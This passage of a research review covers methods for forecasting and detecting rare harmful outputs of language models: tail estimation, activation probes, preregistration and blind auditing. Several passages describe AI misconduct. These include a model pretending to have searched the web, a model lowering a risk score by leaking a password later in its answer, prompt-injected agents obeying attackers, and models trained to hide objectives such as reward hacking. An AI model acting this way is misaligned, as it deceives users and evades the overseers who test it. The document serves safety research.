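Forecasts get worse when the test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. Failures may also cluster in a small part of the input space, so a kind of query missing from the tests can cause a larger error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that, in school mathematics problems with variable details, a small set of inputs causes failures at disproportionately high rates.

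Forecasts can be wrong when the test environment differs from deployment, even if the queries are the same. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.4 before its release and counted how often it used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They counted the behavior directly, but a tail forecast based on the same replays would have started from the same faulty measurements.

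Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. But a model could lower its risk score without becoming safer, such as by revealing the password later in its answer, which the score does not measure. The researchers checked 8,064 longer answers per model for this and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

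### Between outside and inside measurement

The tail method uses more information than a test that uses only the model's answers, but less than a probe. A model's last step is to turn its final activation into a probability for every possible next token. The method uses these probabilities but ignores the hidden activations that led to them. A tester without access to the probabilities can approximate an elicitation probability by sending the same query hundreds of times.

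Elicitation probabilities would therefore be a strong baseline for judging any internal warning sign. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o rose before any misaligned answers appeared in the test, but the probability of such answers may have risen too, and measuring it might have given the same warning without examining the model's internals.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied estimators that use activations. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how likely a model is to rank a particular token first when its input is a random string of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input types, they ran the models on 4.3 billion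 random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never find a single case.

Two of their estimators use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution q, in which the rare output is more common, and correct for the change:

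estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 if the output occurs, 0 if not]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, and q(x) is its probability under the distribution used for sampling. Suppose the output occurs on only one input, which has a probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q. Among 1,000 samples from q, about 100 produce the output. Each of these counts as p(x)/q(x), or 0.00001, instead of 1, so the average over all 1,000 samples is about one in a million, the correct probability. One estimator chooses q by treating each input token separately, and the other accounts for interactions between tokens.

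Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behavior. The researchers' other approach, activation extrapolation, does not. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final activation on each input into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and then combines the a from one input with the b from another. For example, suppose the target token wins if a + b is above 10, and four inputs give these values:

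| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The target token never wins on these four inputs, but the a from the first input and the b from the second add up to 12, so one of the 16 combinations produces the token and the estimate is 1/16. With 65,536 inputs, the method has 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is right only if a and b are independent. If a high a never occurs with a high b, as in these four inputs, the true probability is zero. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and extends the curve to the point where the target wins.

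Both importance-sampling estimators did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than using the single best constant estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton still want better activation-based methods because searching for examples sometimes cannot work. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to calculate by treating the function's output as random.

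This ranking depends partly on how the estimates are scored. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule cannot handle. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a rule that accepts zeros without this adjustment.

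Parulekar and Liu also propose a new activation method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be reached in six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those that bring the target token closest to being the model's output, makes small random changes to them and repeats. On Wu and Hilton's models and inputs, it did better than every earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models when the score penalized over- and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it usually overestimates. The new method's estimates were sometimes far too low, which they attribute to a poor fit between the assumed distribution and the real activations.

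Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build a chain of this kind without activations in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only prompts and the model's answers. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how common the behavior is in use.

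The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats random sampling, but only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Combining tail forecasts with activations

The estimators of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu extend a distribution of activations into its tail, but only to predict a single token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, come closer to forecasting harmful answers. They steer a model with its refusal direction to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would give them. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

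Their measurements show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the elicitation probability in Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%.

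Angell and colleagues then used these probabilities to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, and report that the forecasts were reliable. The test was easy because they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the other 70%, which is only about 2.3 times as many. They also split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both sets.

In that study, using activations reduces the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities, but the forecast still relies on output probabilities. Parulekar and Liu suggest feeding their activation-based estimates into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, though they do not try it. Neither study fits a tail to projections or probe scores. Such a fit would take little computation, since a probe needs one run of the model per query and no sampled answers. But a probe can give high scores to harmless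 requests on dangerous subjects, as Schwarz's probes did. A tail fitted to probe scores would predict only how high the scores will go, whereas an elicitation probability is already the chance of harm. To estimate risk from the scores, a developer would have to know how often such high scores lead to harm, which requires examples of a behavior that testing never produced.

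## How to design a real test of a forecast

Williams and colleagues' forecast for the browser tool was about 20 times too low. The error was easy to see because they made the forecast before GPT-5.4's release. Many forecasts of model behavior are tested less rigorously. The researchers already have the outcomes while they are deciding how to make the forecast, so a method can look accurate without having predicted anything.

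### How a forecast can look better than it is

Researchers sometimes choose a setting after they know the outcome. Suppose a method has a setting with nine possible values, which give forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%. For any true rate in that range, one of the nine forecasts will be within 5 points, even if the method has no information about the model. *From Data to Behavior* left this kind of freedom in its steering strength, and the cutoff below which it treated a change as no change also varied between models and tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing every setting from earlier training runs and keeping it for the new ones.

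Fitting a line to the results it is meant to predict can inflate its apparent accuracy. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each model's line to that model's own results, the median R² for unsafe advice was 0.93. For models left out of the fit it was 0.67, and only this second figure measures how well the method forecasts.

Choosing a layer raises the same problem, because a researcher can train a probe on every layer and report the best. Suppose 12 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 12 will score about 0.75 on average. Errors in neighboring layers tend to be correlated, so the real effect is usually smaller. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on the test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on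 average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the final one only because of this choice.

The inflation was smaller in two studies of language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.001 to 0.019 per task, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no inflation from tuning its probes. The risk is probably greatest with small test sets, because their scores are noisier.

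The safeguard is to choose the layer using the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) divided that data into five parts, trained a probe on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part and all 32 layers. It then used the test data to evaluate the earliest layer with the best score. This method keeps the choice of layer from biasing the test result, but the chosen layer may still be a poor one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a generic rule of this kind picked layers 4 and 5 for two lie detectors, which then did little better than chance on most tests. There may also be too little data for choosing the layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, warns that the margin of error for a selected layer doesn't account for the selection. For one of its models, the data for choosing the layer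 contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios.

A probe can score well by recognizing near-duplicates of its training examples. If 30% of the test cases also appear in the training data and the probe gets all of those right, its accuracy will be 72% even if it is right on only 60% of new cases. The refusal benchmark that Gao audited has this kind of overlap, and 52 of the repeated test requests were in the data that set the alarm's threshold. Test designers can guard against this by deciding what counts as the same case and keeping all its versions on one side of the split. Rewordings of a question, repeated attempts at a task and datasets from one source should stay together. Gao also removed a marker from an early version of his AgentDojo test because it differed between cases and a probe could have used it to identify them.

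A forecast also looks better when it is compared with nothing or with a weak baseline. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used small symbolic worlds to test whether a language model's activations contain the path the model did not choose. Sion fixed the probe in advance and ran it once on a sealed test. Its accuracy on pairs of worlds was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A later analysis found that a decoder able to identify the chosen path can work out the other by elimination, so a high score would not have shown that the model represented the path it rejected.

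Even the level of chance needs checking. In a follow-up experiment, each pair of worlds had two candidate answers, and the right answer differed between the worlds. Guessing separately in each world gets both right a quarter of the time, but always guessing opposite answers for the two worlds gets both right half the time. Sion had planned to treat 0.25 as chance. After simulations revealed the error, and before recording the activations, Sion switched to accuracy on single worlds, where chance is 0.5. The probe scored 0.521, which could easily be luck.

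### Recording the forecast before the outcome

Preregistration means writing down the predictions and the analysis before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that it matters more when experiments are inexpensive, because researchers can rerun them until they get the result they want. The plan can specify a scoring rule, a data split or a decision threshold, not just a significance test.

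*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics in five language models. The researchers wrote a plan for each model and committed it to a public version history before they had any held-out results for that model. Later plans drew on lessons from earlier models, which is legitimate because none of those lessons came from the results of the model being tested. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studied models of fluid flow, was stricter. Its program opened the sealed test data only if the researchers had committed the plan and left it unchanged.

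*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) provides hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes, but notes that a hash shows only that a file is unchanged, not when it was frozen. The prices being forecast were already public, so readers must trust the researchers' account that nobody looked at them. Depositing the plan with an independent registry establishes when it was frozen. Researchers can rule out any look at the outcome by predicting something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests registering an analysis for a model that its developer has not released, with rules precise enough for an outsider to tell which release qualifies.

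Predictions fixed in advance often fail. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of failures in merging models, lists 14 predictions and how confident the researchers were in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Google's Gemma, the result was the opposite of the prediction.

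### The eight parts of a claim

Gao requires anyone who presents a probe as an alarm to specify eight things, which he calls an Operational Validity Contract. The table applies them to his AgentDojo test.

| Part | What it specifies | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | Whether the agent carries out the attacker's instruction |
| Observable information | What a rival without activations may use | Everything visible up to the tool result that contains the instruction |
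| Identity | Which cases count as the same | Cases that share a user task |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | Before the agent's next action |
| Unit | What counts as one false alarm | One case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The rival's features, data and computation | Word patterns, task details and forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | The cases and rule that set the threshold | The highest harmless scores in a separate set of cases |
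| Cost | Computation, human review and harm from wrong interventions | Measured only in part |

A claim with a different unit or timing is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

The contract supports three levels of claim, each of which requires everything below it.

| Claim | Additional evidence required | Gao's tests that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | A probe fixed in advance ranks unseen cases well | All four |
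| It adds predictive value | The probe improves on a capable rival with the same information, by a margin that excludes zero | High-stakes inputs and refusals |
| It supports an alarm policy | A threshold set on independent cases keeps false alarms within budget and catches enough real cases | None |

The tests of high-stakes inputs and refusals could not reach the top level because Gao had already seen results on those benchmarks and had not decided in advance how many real cases the test data must contain. They also missed the 80% catch rate he required at both false-alarm limits. On AgentDojo, a check on the training data had suggested that adding activations did not help, but Gao still ran the locked test once and reported the failure.

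A forecast's accuracy doesn't establish whether acting on its alarms helps. Gao cites work in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful when it intervened.

### A replication that set no threshold

For a second test with agents, Gao reused the layer and method from AgentDojo and froze the protocol in advance. A browser agent worked in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the monitor predicted before each action whether the agent would fail its task. The test produced 173 valid runs with 2,237 steps. Gao recorded 12 technical failures and did not replace them.

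The thousands of steps do not count as thousands of independent cases. Gao used the task template as the unit, since several runs can come from one template and each run has many steps. The calibration data had only 23 harmless templates, six short of the 29 needed to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so he set no threshold and the monitor abstained. The best rate that 23 cases could certify is

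1 − 0.05^(1/23) = 12.2%

The replication did not reach the second level of claim either. Activations alone had an AUROC of 0.874, but adding them to the text-only baseline raised its AUROC by only about 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.06. The test data also had 28 harmless templates, one short of the minimum Gao had fixed. The test found no reliable gain, but with this few tasks it can't show that activations are useless for predicting the agent's failures. The minimum number of templates depends only on the target rate, so a researcher can calculate it before running any tasks and collect more if necessary.

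### The information ceiling

Activations add no information for a predictor that already has everything the model has read. In Gao's notation,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here Y is the outcome, A the activation and O everything the model has read. With fixed weights and no randomness in the model's internal computation, A = f(O), where f is the model itself. Any probe h that reads the activation is therefore also a predictor that reads the text:

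h(A) = h(f(O))

Suppose a probe estimates a 0.8 chance that a model will refuse a prompt. A predictor that works from the text could run its own copy of the model on the prompt, apply the same probe and also get 0.8. So a predictor with the text, the model and unlimited compute doesn't need a reading from the monitored run.

A probe's practical advantage must come from using less computation, running faster or needing fewer labelled examples, and each needs its own measurement. Gao found that saving one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a model run of about 26 milliseconds, and added 0.067% when the model processed eight inputs at once. His text-based rival used forecasts from a model twice the size of the agent's. He did not match the two for computation, so his results don't show how well a text-based rival would do with the same amount. To show that a probe needs fewer labelled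 examples, a researcher could train it and its rival on 50, 200 and 1,000 examples and compare them at each size.

The ceiling holds only if the rival has everything the model read. An outside auditor may lack the developer's system prompt or the hidden reasoning that came before the answer. Activations can then add information in the strict sense, and Gao asks researchers to state what the rival was missing. The ceiling also fails if the text alone does not determine the activations, for example when someone adds random noise or an undisclosed steering vector during the run.

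Forecasts that compare models are another exception. A forecast based on reading the insecure code in Wen and colleagues' experiments is the same for every checkpoint, but activations differ between checkpoints and might show which ones the code makes worse. The ceiling applies again only if the rival method also has each checkpoint's weights. In principle, internal measurements are therefore most useful when the same data affect models differently.

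### What the main studies fixed in advance

| Study | Fixed before the researchers used the outcome |
|---|---|
| *From Data to Behavior* | The signature of the training data, but not the steering strength |
| Liu and colleagues | The value vectors and the layer, which they chose by how well steering worked |
| Chen and colleagues, on reading training data | The statistical model, fitted to weaker models and other datasets |
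| Mukherjee and colleagues | The line, fitted without the model it predicted |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | The toxic persona feature, though nine of the misaligned models had helped to select it |
| Kirch and colleagues | The probes, trained without the type of attack they had to predict |
| Goel and colleagues | The refusal direction and the layer |
| Lu and colleagues | The Assistant Axis, though the test used the same roles that defined it |
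| Huang and colleagues | The causal model and the subspaces, found on questions in their original form |
| Schwarz | The thresholds and the criteria for success |
| Sadhu and colleagues | The pass mark for their probe |
| Gao, tests with agents | Everything from the layer to the rule for the threshold |
| Jones and colleagues | The line through the ten highest scores, fitted to test queries only |
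| Williams and colleagues | The forecast itself, made before the model's release |

Most of these are tests on data the researchers set aside. Gao's tests with agents and Williams and colleagues' forecasts are stronger because the researchers fixed their predictions before the behavior happened.

### Blind auditing exercises

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams detected that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Such a game is a real test because the auditors can't adjust their method to fit an answer they don't know, but a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the same game.

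Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

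The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which needs no activations, raised the rate to 58.0% by using a second model to write varied opening texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents describing the behavior and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models' answers described faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

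The comparison was not completely blind, because the researchers had refined their tools on six of the 14 behaviors. One of the six, a bias against AI regulation, is also their main example of an internal tool helping. On that behavior, a sparse autoencoder raised success from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, on a kind of model used to develop the tools. Two tools that don't use activations reached 15 in 16. The agent also used some tools poorly, so a more capable agent might get more out of the activations.

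An audit is meant to find what a model already does, so it tests detection, not forecasting. Audits separate the people who know the answer from the people who must find it, and this would work equally well for testing a forecast.

### A protocol for 40 unseen datasets

Suppose a team wants to know whether the projection difference can forecast how much fine-tuning will change a model's sycophancy. One group makes the forecasts and another does the training. The forecasters have results from 20 earlier datasets, which they may study freely. The trainers then collect 40 new datasets from new sources. Ten are ordinary data, 15 contain visible flattery in varying amounts, and 15 come from a sycophantic model but have been screened to remove every visible sign of sycophancy.

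Before any training on the new datasets, the team freezes:

- the model, the type of fine-tuning, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data
- the persona vector and its layer, which they choose on the earlier datasets
- the test questions, the judge and the rule for failed runs
- the line that converts a projection difference ΔP into a change in the sycophancy score, ŷ = a + bΔP, fitted to the 20 earlier runs
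- the comparators, the score and the pass mark

The forecasters predict the change in score for each dataset and deposit their predictions, with the frozen plan, in a public registry that records the date. The trainers then fine-tune the model twice on each dataset, with different random seeds. The outcome y for each dataset is the change in score, averaged over the two runs. Scores range from 0 to 100.

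The team compares its forecasts with three baselines. The first predicts no change, and the second predicts the average change in the 20 earlier runs. The third is a language model that is given a sample of each new dataset and the results of the earlier runs. The team converts the model's ratings into forecasts with a line fitted to the same 20 runs, so that this baseline also draws on past results. Mukherjee and colleagues' line can't serve as a baseline because it needs the trained model's behavior, but the team could report it separately to show what a few tests after training would reveal.

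The score compares squared errors:

skill = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the comparator's forecast for dataset i. A skill of 0 means the two forecasts are equally accurate, and a negative skill means the comparator is more accurate. To pass, the activation forecast needs a skill of at least 0.2 against the language model and must be closer to the outcome on at least 26 of the 40 datasets. If each forecast were equally likely to be closer, the activation forecast would be closer on 26 or more datasets only 4% of the time. If it were really closer on 75% of such datasets, it would reach 26 about 95% of the time, but with a true rate of 65% it would do so only a little over half the time.

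Comparing the two training runs shows how much forecast error is unavoidable. If the squared difference between their results averages 16, the mean of the two results has a noise variance of 4, so even a perfect forecast would have an average squared error of about 4.

The team also names the 15 screened datasets in advance as a secondary test, because reading the text should help least there. Activations would need to give the better forecast on at least 12 of the 15, which would happen by luck 1.8% of the time. Passing either test would show that activations add predictive value, but it would not justify an alarm that blocks datasets. Certifying a false-alarm rate of even 10% would require setting aside at least 29 harmless datasets to choose the threshold.

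The table shows two invented results for the main test.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, no change | 144 | 144 |
| Average squared error, average of earlier runs | 120 | 120 |
| Average squared error, language model | 64 | 64 |
| Average squared error, activations | 49 | 60 |
| Skill against the average of earlier runs | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Skill against the language model | 0.23 | 0.06 |
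| Datasets on which activations were closer | 28 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

In result B, the activation forecast has half the error of the average and would look impressive without the language model for comparison. It still fails the test, because the language model does almost as well by reading the data. An error above 120 would be a worse failure, since a developer would then forecast better by assuming that every dataset has the average effect.
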